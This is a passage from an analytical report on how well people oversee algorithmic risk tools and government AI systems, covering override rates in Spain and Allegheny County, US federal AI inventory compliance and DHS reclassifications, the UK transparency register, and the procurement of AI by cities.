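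The New York Times also found that 55 of 98 murdered women in a judicial review had scored negligible or low. Judging the tool from that figure requires knowing what share of all assessed women received those scores. If 85 per cent did, the victims were less likely than other women to have scored negligible or low, and the tool was detecting some of the danger. The 55 deaths are still a strong reason to examine what officers knew in those cases. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025 (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025), so the 95 per cent figure describes the older system.

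Catalonia's prisons use another tool, RisCanvi, to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Professionals make the final assessment, which seems to match the algorithm's in "the great majority" of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. That phrase is too vague to use in the formula, since it could mean 60 per cent or 99 per cent.

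Martínez Cristóbal writes in a socio-legal study of both Spanish tools that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgement, but a high rate of agreement doesn't establish this. Castillo Ocaranza, who has researched the Catalan tool, says it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. Experts might therefore agree with it often even without seeing its score. The prisons could distinguish between the two explanations by having staff record an assessment before they see the score.

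Prison staff do have at least one specific reason to depart from the algorithm's assessment. Euronews (2024) reported that an audit by the firm Dribia, using justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020, found no serious discrimination by age, gender or nationality. However, the audit found that the algorithm had failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who were violent in prison were likely to reoffend. If staff know about this weakness, they can assess those prisoners more closely, and an inspector can check whether they do.

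### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, unintentionally ran something close to a test with seeded errors. Since August 2016, its child-welfare hotline staff have had a tool that scores each report of possible maltreatment from 1 to 20, partly by predicting whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. But a fault fed some wrong inputs into the tool, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared staff decisions with both the displayed and the corrected versions.

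Staff sent 66 per cent of the flagged cases for investigation. Among cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, they sent 57 per cent. So they rejected 34 per cent of all flags and 43 per cent of the mistaken ones. The rates for the systems so far have different denominators:

| System | Period | Cases counted | Overridden | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Ministry figure from 2015 | All profilings | 0.58% | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska |
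| VioGén | 2014 study, similar figure from officials in 2024 | All risk scores | About 5% | AlgorithmWatch, The Star |
| Allegheny County | August 2016 to December 2017 | Only cases with a "mandatory" flag | 34% | *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* |

The Allegheny staff didn't follow the flags blindly, but they were only moderately good at telling mistaken flags from correct ones. If 20 of every 100 flags were mistaken, staff would have rejected about 9 of those 20 and about 25 of the other 80, so most of their overrides would have gone against a correctly calculated flag. By the tool's own standard, their overrides would have done more good than harm only if about 40 per cent or more of the flags were mistaken.

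A correct flag means only that the software worked as its designers intended. Staff had to decide whether a family needed a visit now, and they could reasonably reject a correct flag if, for example, someone had recently investigated the same family.

Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of those with a higher true score for investigation, and only around 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases.

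Staff need not have noticed the fault to do this. They had the caller's account and could look up the county's records, which were correct even when the tool misread them. A worker who saw a long history of reports would have sent the case for investigation whatever the score. This is still useful oversight, but it depends on access to the original records and time to read them. The tool displayed no explanation of its score. The paper suggests that a list of inputs might have exposed the fault, or might instead have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records.

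The staff had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, finds that less experienced workers follow the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions without them. This fits Bainbridge's argument about lost skill, although inexperienced staff might rely more on any kind of guidance. If the pattern holds as senior staff leave, the 43 per cent figure may overstate how many mistaken flags a newer team would reject.

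### Staff discretion and racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, argued that the same county's staff made the tool's results less unequal. When the county sent them corrected data, they repeated the analysis, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*", reported the new figures:

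| Decisions, 2016–18 | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The comparison depends on the simulation's rule that every child labelled high-risk is investigated. That rule would mean investigating 58 per cent of all children, whereas staff investigated about 47 per cent of the Black and white children in the data. Nobody had proposed such a policy, and a stricter cut-off might have produced a different gap. Before the county introduced the tool, the gap in staff decisions was already only 7.8 points (50.5 per cent against 42.7). Staff seem to have roughly kept that gap rather than adopt the larger one that strictly following the tool would have produced.

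A smaller racial gap doesn't show that staff chose the right families. The first analysis found the tool alone more accurate than staff, at 51.0 per cent against 46.5. On the corrected data staff scored higher, at 50.4 per cent against 48.4 for the tool, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any clear conclusion about which is more accurate. They add that staff weren't trying to predict the outcomes used to score them. The finding about the racial gap barely changed after the correction, so it is more reliable than the finding about accuracy.

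Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, defended the tool in an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. She said nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The simulation doesn't address her point about how staff would decide without a tool, because it compares staff who have the tool with the tool alone.

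### Outcomes that nobody observes

Accuracy is hard to measure in these systems partly because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. An agency learns what an investigator would find in a home only if it sends one, and a court learns whether a defendant would offend on release only if it releases him. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose a tool rates 1,000 defendants as high risk. Judges release 300 of them, and 60 of those (20 per cent) commit another offence. That rate is not enough to show that the tool exaggerates the danger, because the judges presumably released the defendants who looked safest. Anywhere from none to all of the 700 detained defendants might have offended if released, so the true rate for the whole group is between 6 per cent (60 out of 1,000) and 76 per cent (760 out of 1,000).

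Eticas describes an official Catalan study with outcomes for 410 prisoners who received temporary release in 2010, about 12 per cent of the study's sample. Of those whom RisCanvi had rated as a medium or high risk for violence, 42.7 per cent did not reoffend while out. This figure covers only prisoners whom officials had decided to let out, so it does not measure the rate of false alarms among all prisoners.

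Missing outcomes also distort the record of overrides. If a judge releases a defendant the tool rated as dangerous and he offends, the mistake is visible, but if she detains one the tool rated as safe, nobody can show that he would have stayed out of trouble. Reviewers who override towards caution therefore accumulate few visible errors, however many they make.

Researchers can recover some of the missing information when a court assigns cases to judges at random. Suppose a stricter judge releases 300 out of 1,000 defendants and 60 offend, while a more lenient judge with a similar group releases 500 and 130 offend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, an estimated 35 per cent of the defendants on whom they disagree would offend if released (70 out of 200). This method does not measure the risk among the 500 whom both would detain, and it fails if each judge is lenient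 towards different people.

### A trial with hospital records

Another solution is to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on the decision. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, did this in a randomised trial (n = 4,681) of a similar child-protection tool in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20, and did so in at least 73 per cent of decisions. Statewide hospital records showed which children had suffered harm serious enough to need treatment, whether or not anyone had investigated their families.

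Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. With the tool, the teams investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health. They didn't investigate more of the children with high scores, so they weren't following the score more closely. According to the notes from the meetings, the teams seem to have used the score as a prompt to discuss things it didn't measure, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances.

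A manager who judged this trial by how often teams departed from the score could easily have concluded that the tool was failing. The score predicted whether a child would end up in foster care, but the teams needed to know which families a visit would help, and a high-risk family may already have had several visits that changed nothing.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool would also have outperformed the tool alone. This evidence is weaker because legal and practical obstacles kept them from testing a group in which the software decided by itself, so they simulated one. Gaps in harm by ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but the changes were not statistically significant at the usual thresholds. Only 4 per cent of the children were Black, so the results for them are even less certain. Hospital records also miss neglect that never leads to an admission.

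The trial differs from the Polish system in almost every way that should matter for oversight. The social workers discussed each case in a group, had information the software lacked, and could ignore the score without giving a reason. The trial can't show which of these differences produced the result, because every team worked under the same conditions, though Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams.

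### Judges and risk scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews early studies of risk tools in pretrial decisions. Detention either did not fall or fell much less than the sharp, lasting drop reformers had hoped for, largely because judges differed so much in how far they followed the tools' recommendations.

Those differences can increase inequality even when the tool recommends release for everyone at low risk. In Kentucky, Albright (2019) found that the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced a risk score, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants got more of the benefit. Individual judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A statewide override rate would reveal neither pattern. If judges overrode 30 per cent of low scores for Black defendants and 20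 per cent for white ones, and both groups had the same number of low scores, the statewide rate would be 25 per cent.

Grimon and Mills point out a limit of the studies by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) and Albright (2023), which compare people just above a cut-off in the score with people just below it. These two groups should be almost identical apart from the recommendation, so the comparison gives a credible estimate of its effect near the cut-off. The effect may be quite different for people with very high or very low scores. The randomised court trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* avoids this problem, but it covered only one judge, whose habits may not be typical.

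Grimon and Mills cite a 2022 study by Angelova and colleagues as evidence both that people make questionable overrides and that experts can partly correct an algorithm's biases. Both findings can be true because the balance of good and bad overrides may vary from judge to judge. A court that wanted to improve its decisions would need to know which judges' overrides turn out well. Restricting every judge's discretion equally would remove the good overrides along with the bad.

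### Loans and fraud alerts

None of these field studies took place in a bank, and their override rates are a poor guide to what underwriters do. An underwriter's employer can at least see within a few years whether approved borrowers repay, but it doesn't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

A bank that evaluates its underwriters by defaults will notice when they approve bad loans, but not when they refuse applicants who would have repaid. It could find some of these mistaken refusals by approving a small random sample of the applicants whom underwriters had refused against the model's recommendation, and accepting the losses. For large loans, those losses may be too high.

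For fraud and money-laundering alerts, the missing outcomes are mostly those of closed cases. If an analyst dismisses an alert and nobody looks at the account again, a missed fraud may never come to light. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that examiners in US federal agencies may rely too heavily on a risk score or look for the kinds of fraud they already know. Ugale asks agencies to design pilots and audits that examine how people use these tools as well as how accurate the tools are. For example, an agency could audit a random sample of dismissed alerts through a blind second review. It could check letters drafted by a language model in the same way, and would then not need to decide whether a caseworker who rewrites one sentence has overridden the software.

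## Counts of compliance with government disclosure and oversight rules

Memorandum M-25-21 gave US federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply its safeguards to high-impact AI systems or stop using them. Agencies also had to publish their progress so outsiders could check it. An agency can fall short by publishing nothing, by classifying a system so that the requirement doesn't apply, or by publishing a record with too little detail to be useful. A missing inventory is easy to spot, but disputing a classification requires knowing how staff use the system. A reviewer who only counts records can also mistake an inadequate record for a complete one.

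### The deadline of 3 April 2026

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which wrote the memorandum, also decided what agencies must report. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks nine questions about safeguards for each high-impact system in full use. They cover testing before deployment, an impact assessment, the likely impacts, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals, and feedback from users and the public. Agencies describe the likely impacts in their own words and answer the other eight questions by picking from a list.

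After the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared some of the answers with the published inventories. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a wide spread of results:

| Agency | High-impact systems | Published record in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 in use | All nine fields filled in; four other systems retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
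| Labor | 1 | Safeguards added to the inventory |
| NASA | 1 | Monitoring unfinished, independent review not completed |
| State | 2 | Some safeguards listed, nothing on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 in use | Some requirements unmet; a records system moved out of the class |
| Energy | 2 previously in use | Both moved out of the class |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Not updated | No new inventory |

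A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed two of them as incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency was still using a high-impact system without all the safeguards, although the memorandum required it to stop unless it had a waiver.

Veterans Affairs had the most work to do and seems to have done it, at least on paper. It pulled back four systems, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. But the nine questions applied to fewer than half of the 215 high-impact systems that Government Executive (2026) counted on the department's list, presumably because the others were still in development, on trial or already retired.

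Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gave a much worse figure within two weeks of the deadline, reporting that more than 85 per cent of high-impact systems in use lacked some required information about safeguards. That count can't include the Veterans Affairs update. Agencies had reported 445 high-impact systems across all stages of development, so 90 complete records would be at least 20 per cent of those in use, leaving at most 80 per cent incomplete. The Brookings figure probably describes the inventories as agencies first published them.

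### Missing inventories and plans

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford audit, compares how agencies responded to two federal disclosure efforts. A 2019 executive order led to a requirement for 40 agencies to publish AI plans, and five (12 per cent) did. By October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies (86 per cent) had responded to a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration by publishing a compliance plan or a statement that they didn't use AI.

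The comparison makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the later figure leaves out small agencies. Of all 266 agencies examined, only 55 had published either document. Still, there had been some improvement since a 2022 assessment, cited in the audit, that called implementation "weak and inconsistent". OMB had by then told agencies to post their inventories at a standard web address, which makes a missing one easy to notice.

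Wang and colleagues also read the plans that 42 agencies filed. Twenty-five agencies reported developing internal guidance on generative AI, 14 specified safeguards and oversight for it, and nine explained how those safeguards worked. An agency could therefore count towards the 86 per cent without explaining how anyone would oversee a system.

The Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory of AI use cases until March 2026, although the requirement dates from 2020, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026). The agency identified no high-impact systems.

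Missing entries in an agency's AI inventory are harder to find than a missing inventory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 inventories in 2023 and recommended that 15 agencies add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. In a separate review, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security didn't verify whether its entries were really AI, and that one of two cybersecurity entries was not.

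The totals also depend on what agencies think they have to list. NASA's inventory grew from 18 uses to 425 in a year, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* notes that the government would have added about 1,000 uses even without NASA, so much of the growth may be real. But a longer list doesn't necessarily mean an agency has become more open or more dependent on AI.

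### Systems moved out of the high-impact class

Once an agency decides that a system isn't high-impact, the nine questions no longer apply to it. The two systems that the Department of Energy removed from the high-impact category in April were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That may have been a fair correction, since an assistant that drafts emails and summarises papers is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. Without a stated reason, though, outsiders can't tell whether the department was correcting a mistake or avoiding the questions.

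Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses by agency and name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Most of the matched uses that were in the stricter class in 2024 stayed there after the administration changed. Agencies kept 175 in that class and moved 32 out, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. They moved eight others in. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the AI's output wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

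The Department of Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 59 per cent of the inventory at Veterans Affairs and 36 per cent at Justice, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The department listed both uses as not yet deployed, so it had no deployed high-impact system for which to answer the nine questions. An outsider can therefore infer little from its silence in April about whether it broke the rule.

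In 2024 the department listed a tool to help with a backlog of reports about the safety of children released from its care. The tool would extract information from the reports and recommend which ones staff should handle first. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool under another title, without mentioning priorities, and the department determined that it wasn't high-impact. The lower classification may be right if the department dropped the ranking function, but if it changed only the description, the tool still affects which children's reports staff handle first.

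Agencies could instead have asked their chief AI officers for waivers, but hardly any did. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool didn't need a waiver, because the Department of Energy hadn't classed it as high-impact. Agencies may have avoided waivers because reclassifying a system removes the same safeguards with less paperwork and publicity. An officer has to justify and report each waiver, and OMB requires the agency to publish the number of requirements it has waived, even if the system is secret.

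Officials now encourage some reclassification. In August 2026, the federal personnel office told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact class, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

### Homeland Security's argument from human review

In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 are presumed high-impact under the memorandum, but DHS determined that they were not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that, for most of the 46, DHS argued that the tool supports a decision without being its principal basis.

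One of them is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since June 2025. Language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers use the results as leads. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* gives three reasons for leaving it out of the class: the output is only address data, officers "review and validate the AI-driven outputs before determining actions", and enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

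The argument about address data is the strongest. Copying an address from a warrant is a narrow task, and an officer can check the result against the original page. The argument about review can't settle whether the use is high-impact, because M-25-21 provides that a use may be high-impact with or without human oversight. The argument about the full investigation depends on how much the lead matters, and DHS gives no figures on that. The entry doesn't include the share of addresses that are wrong, the share of leads officers reject or the time they spend on each lead. If 5 per cent of leads contain a wrong address and officers reject 2 per cent of leads, they stop at most 40 per cent of the errors, and the rest could send officers to the wrong home.

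In the case against DHS, Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that people can't review an output independently once they have seen it. Green and Chen's experiments partly support this, since people's judgments shifted towards a model's estimate. But an output can influence a decision without being its principal basis. Otherwise, almost any software an official consults would qualify.

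Her example of the border surveillance towers is better. The towers, built by the defence company Anduril, detect people and alert border agents. DHS argues that the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. The disagreement is partly about which decision counts. The memorandum covers "decisions or actions". An agent may base an arrest on what he sees when he arrives, but sending armed agents to a particular spot is an action that rests mainly on the alert. Human review also doesn't help with people the towers miss, because agents receive no alert to check.

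DHS gave the stricter "high-impact" label to Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by face or fingerprint. Froude therefore overstates when she writes that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact. Agents had been using the app since May 2025, yet in January 2026 ICE still had no fail-safe or appeal process for it and hadn't finished the impact assessment.

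The wording of the test makes these disputes hard to settle. Analyzing the department's 2024 inventory, Just Security argued that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the main one. On that reading, more of the 46 uses would count as high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether AI is part of a decision process at all. But a test based on that question would also cover trivial tools, and agencies might then treat the safeguards as a formality.

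### Later changes at Homeland Security

DHS updated its inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the new version with the one from January:

- Customs and Border Protection moved an identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact class without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard answers it had already filled in.
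- ICE moved its licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage and deleted its safeguard answers, which had all read "in-progress".
- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. The January version had listed it as not yet deployed.
- The Transportation Security Administration moved a screening tool into the high-impact class and described its safeguards, but marked appeals as not applicable.

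Moving the licence-plate tool back to the pilot stage reduces the number of high-impact systems in use with unfinished safeguards, but the inventory doesn't show that ICE finished any of those safeguards. It also gives no reason for treating a system as a pilot after months of operation. With the traveller tool, outsiders lost answers they could have used to check what the agency had done. The translation tool would have distorted a count made in January, because anyone relying on the inventory would have counted the tool as not yet needing the safeguards.

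The update also had good points. DHS explained why it downgraded a visa database, which it described as an advanced search function. It retired ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. And it revised the inventory mid-year, which gave outsiders two versions to compare.

A new DHS directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, complained in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the duties to report and renew waivers in memorandum M-25-21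 should still apply to safeguards for high-impact AI. The department's own prohibitions have no such protection where they go further than the law and the memorandum.

### The British register

Britain's public register has a wider scope under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers tools that have a significant influence on a decision process with public effect or that interact directly with the public. A department can't leave out a tool just because an official makes the final decision, but it still has to judge whether the tool's influence is "significant".

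The government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021, and public bodies published very little for more than two years. It began to make records mandatory for central departments in March 2024. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025. Of these, 53 were less than a year old, so only six had existed a year earlier. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Making records mandatory seems to have increased publication far more than the earlier voluntary approach did.

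The total can't show what share of tools have a record, because nobody outside government knows how many records there should be. It also includes voluntary records, such as Camden Council's on a tool that finds tenants falling behind on rent. A record for the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer counts as much as one for a system that helps decide who gets a benefit.

The government did set a target that could be measured against a known total. Departments were to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March of that year, and the Government Digital Service reports that they did. The target left out tools that departments had overlooked, or that they found or introduced after March. It also left out arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent organisations that run many public services, although the mandate applies to those that provide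 frontline services or deal with the public. The Government Digital Service describes the result as "a full picture" of central government services, but a department could have met the target without searching thoroughly for its tools.

A record describes what a tool is for, how it works and how it affects decisions. Since May 2025, the template has covered the data used to develop a model separately from the data it processes in operation. This would help a journalist ask, for example, whether a benefits model built on old claims still suits current claimants.

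In March 2026, the Government Digital Service analysed published records to find out how far they increase people's understanding of algorithmic tools and their trust in how government uses them. It reports that the exercise "provided insights" but doesn't say what they were. Analysing records could show whether they are clear and complete. To find out whether they change anyone's trust, the researchers would also have to question people who had read them and people who hadn't, and compare their answers.

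### Thin records and daily review

An inventory can list every system and still give readers almost no useful information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text". In the 2024 inventories, agencies flagged 227 systems as likely to affect rights or safety, but Gizmodo reported that they hadn't stated who built 60 of them. A person who suspects that one of those 60 systems harmed her wouldn't know which company to ask about it.

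Reviewers can also disagree about whether a thin record complies. In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office found that the January inventory from DHS contained the required information, according to EconoTimes (*GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford accused the department of missing even the administration's minimal transparency standards (*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, 2026). They may have applied different tests. An entry of "in-progress" would satisfy an auditor checking that each field has an answer, but not a critic who wants to know whether a safeguard exists.

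Even if an agency gave positive answers to all nine of OMB's questions, those answers would not show how many cases a reviewer handles, how often he overrules the system or how many of its errors he misses. An agency whose staff followed most of a tool's mistaken flags, as Allegheny County's hotline staff did, could still truthfully report that it had tested the tool, trained its staff and set up monitoring. It could also truthfully report having an appeal process that hardly anyone uses.

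An empty inventory field doesn't prove that review is poor. The State Department's inventory had nothing on appeals for two systems, but its officials may still correct mistakes carefully. To find out, an inspector would need each system's logs and a sample of cases to re-decide. Getting them may depend on a supplier, since Brookings found that contractors had helped build 72 per cent of the deployed systems for which agencies disclosed the origin.

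## Procurement records and interviews with officials

To measure how many of its software's mistakes caseworkers miss, the benefits agency would need logs of every recommendation and override, permission to add deliberate errors to the caseload, and notice from the supplier before the model changes. If the contract omits these, the supplier can later refuse them or charge extra, and by then the agency may depend too heavily on the system to stop using it.

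Much of the evidence on how public bodies buy AI comes from interviews. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and checked some of their answers against the cities' purchasing handbooks and contract templates. Five of the cities couldn't develop AI themselves, so they depended on suppliers.

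### From need to update

An agency should write down, when it first defines its need, which decisions the software may inform, which it must not make, and what error rate would count as failure. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes putting the permitted and forbidden uses into the contract. Agencies often don't record their requirements at all. Brauneis and Goodman, in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, asked 42 American agencies for records about their algorithms, and most had no record of what problem the software was meant to solve or how they would judge its success.

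During the tender, the agency needs documentation of the training data, tests and error rates. One city that Johnson and colleagues describe had ten employees score each bid on criteria such as the project plan, then invited the top three bidders to give a live demonstration. Bidders choose what to demonstrate, so the software's mistakes are unlikely to appear. The cities' usual software checks covered security, ease of use and compatibility, on the assumption that a program does what its makers intended. One team that bought a chatbot never discussed the possibility of wrong answers with the supplier.

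Other buyers ask suppliers for information but receive little. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 questions for suppliers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed forms. Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance. Twenty-two disclosed almost nothing about training data, and one supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". None of the reported tests used public data, so buyers couldn't easily compare products.

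One supplier wrote on its form that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". If the reviewers are the agency's own caseworkers, the supplier is relying on them to catch any bias, even though the agency is using the form to find out whether the system is biased.

These forms are voluntary, and the coalition's public collection of them is also a marketplace, so suppliers wrote partly to attract customers. Suppliers may tell a serious buyer more in private, and some officials told Kuehnert and colleagues that they treat a vague answer as the start of a conversation. The counts cover only what a buyer can learn from the form.

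The contract has to secure the rights to logs, audit and exit. The cities had to sign before they could use a system behind a supplier's paywall, and they seldom renegotiated afterwards. Once the software began to cause harm, three employees regretted terms they had agreed to. Another city couldn't reach its supplier, and its contract limited it to five support calls. A supplier can also limit the right to audit by making audits unaffordable, unless the contract sets the price. *The urban right to AI* recommends agreeing the prices of audits and updates in advance, along with the conditions for pausing, rolling back or retiring the system.

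During configuration, someone sets the score at which the software recommends stopping a payment. Suppose a cut-off of 80 flags 400 claims, of which 100 are correct and should continue to be paid, and a cut-off of 70 flags 1,000, of which 400 are correct. The lower cut-off finds 300 more overpayments, but it also puts payments at risk for 300 more people who are entitled to them. Caseworkers have two and a half times as many files to review, so without extra staff they have 60 per cent less time for each. An agency that accepts the supplier's default cut-off lets the supplier decide how many entitled people to flag in order to find more overpayments, and how much time caseworkers have to check each case.

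Before the system goes live, the agency needs access to test it on its own cases. Suppliers often refused to give the interviewed cities accuracy figures for separate demographic groups. One city that bought gunshot detection software received no performance results and no advice on measuring performance, so its staff devised their own measures. Even a supplier's honest figures can be hard to interpret. In another city, a privacy manager's department asks for a standard statistical measure of fit, but the manager wondered how anyone would know whether the answer was good. An agency could avoid part of this problem by running a few hundred closed claims through the software and counting the wrong recommendations. It would need staff time and reliable answers for those claims, but no access to the code.

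The supplier keeps changing the product after launch. The agency needs notice of each change and a chance to repeat its test, because an update can alter the error rate that caseworkers have learned to expect. It also needs a workable way to leave the supplier, including getting its data and logs in a form that another supplier can use.

### Purchases that bypass tendering

Many AI tools never go through these steps. Cities let employees buy cheap items on a government payment card, without a tender or a negotiated contract, and accept free services and donations. Some cities "piggyback" on a contract that another government negotiated, usually without adding their own terms. One official ran a generative AI pilot that cost five dollars. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its supplier.

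The price limits exist because a city can't run a tender for every small purchase. But a low price is a poor indicator of low risk for software that handles personal data.

Suppliers also added AI features to software that cities already had under contract, so reviewers had no new purchase to examine. Some suppliers wouldn't let a city opt out of the features or of having its data used for training. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker. Others struggled to switch off AI features in office software they depended on.

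Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities outside formal tendering. Nineteen interviews can't establish that share, but the cities' written rules do contain the loophole. Three cities had responded with a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools. Its value depends on whether reviewers can block a purchase. When a supplier told an official called Rebecca (a pseudonym) that its model's performance was "proprietary", she cancelled the purchase, because city policy required purchases to pass the review. Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards.

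### Procurement as policymaking

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that design choices such as the cut-off for stopping payments are policy, and that an agency gives up part of its job when it leaves them to a supplier. Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that Wisconsin used in sentencing. Wisconsin bars judges from using gender as a sentencing factor, but a challenge that reached its highest court never established how COMPAS used gender. The state said that the software compared each offender with a group of the same gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had deliberated about this before buying the software.

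A separate scale for women might be defensible if they reoffend less often than men with similar records, because a single scale would then exaggerate their risk. But a public body should make that choice and give its reasons, and procurement law doesn't prompt it to. The law is designed to secure a good price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. People affected by the system, such as benefit claimants whose payments stop, have no say in the purchase.

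Mulligan and Bamberger would apply administrative law, under which an agency consults experts and the public and records its reasons, and a court can overturn an arbitrary choice. No city can hold a consultation about every software update, but they would reserve the process for design choices that make policy, for instance by limiting officials' later discretion. Someone still has to recognise those choices among hundreds of technical settings, and the officials least able to do so probably work in the small cities that rely most on suppliers.

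### Records requests and trade secrets

Brauneis and Goodman sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states, and published the results in 2018. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Of the 16 courts asked about a risk-assessment tool, 15 provided no information about it, most of them saying that records law didn't apply to them.

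Many agencies had nothing to hand over because they had never had access to the model themselves. This is worse than a refusal, because officials who withhold a document can still use it to check the system.

Missing documents also become expensive to recover. In a lawsuit over MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment-benefits software, the plaintiffs wanted records of how contractors had customised its decision rules, who made each change and why. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), three contractors claimed that the rules and documentation were trade secrets, and the state's technology department estimated that complying could cost more than $1 million. A contract could have required the contractors to hand over each change, with its author and reason, when they made it.

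*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) sets out the suppliers' case for secrecy. Companies spend heavily on developing these systems, and fewer will invest if competitors can copy them. American freedom-of-information law therefore lets agencies withhold trade secrets. Secrecy can also be defended on security grounds, because dishonest claimants could learn from a published fraud score which answers to avoid.

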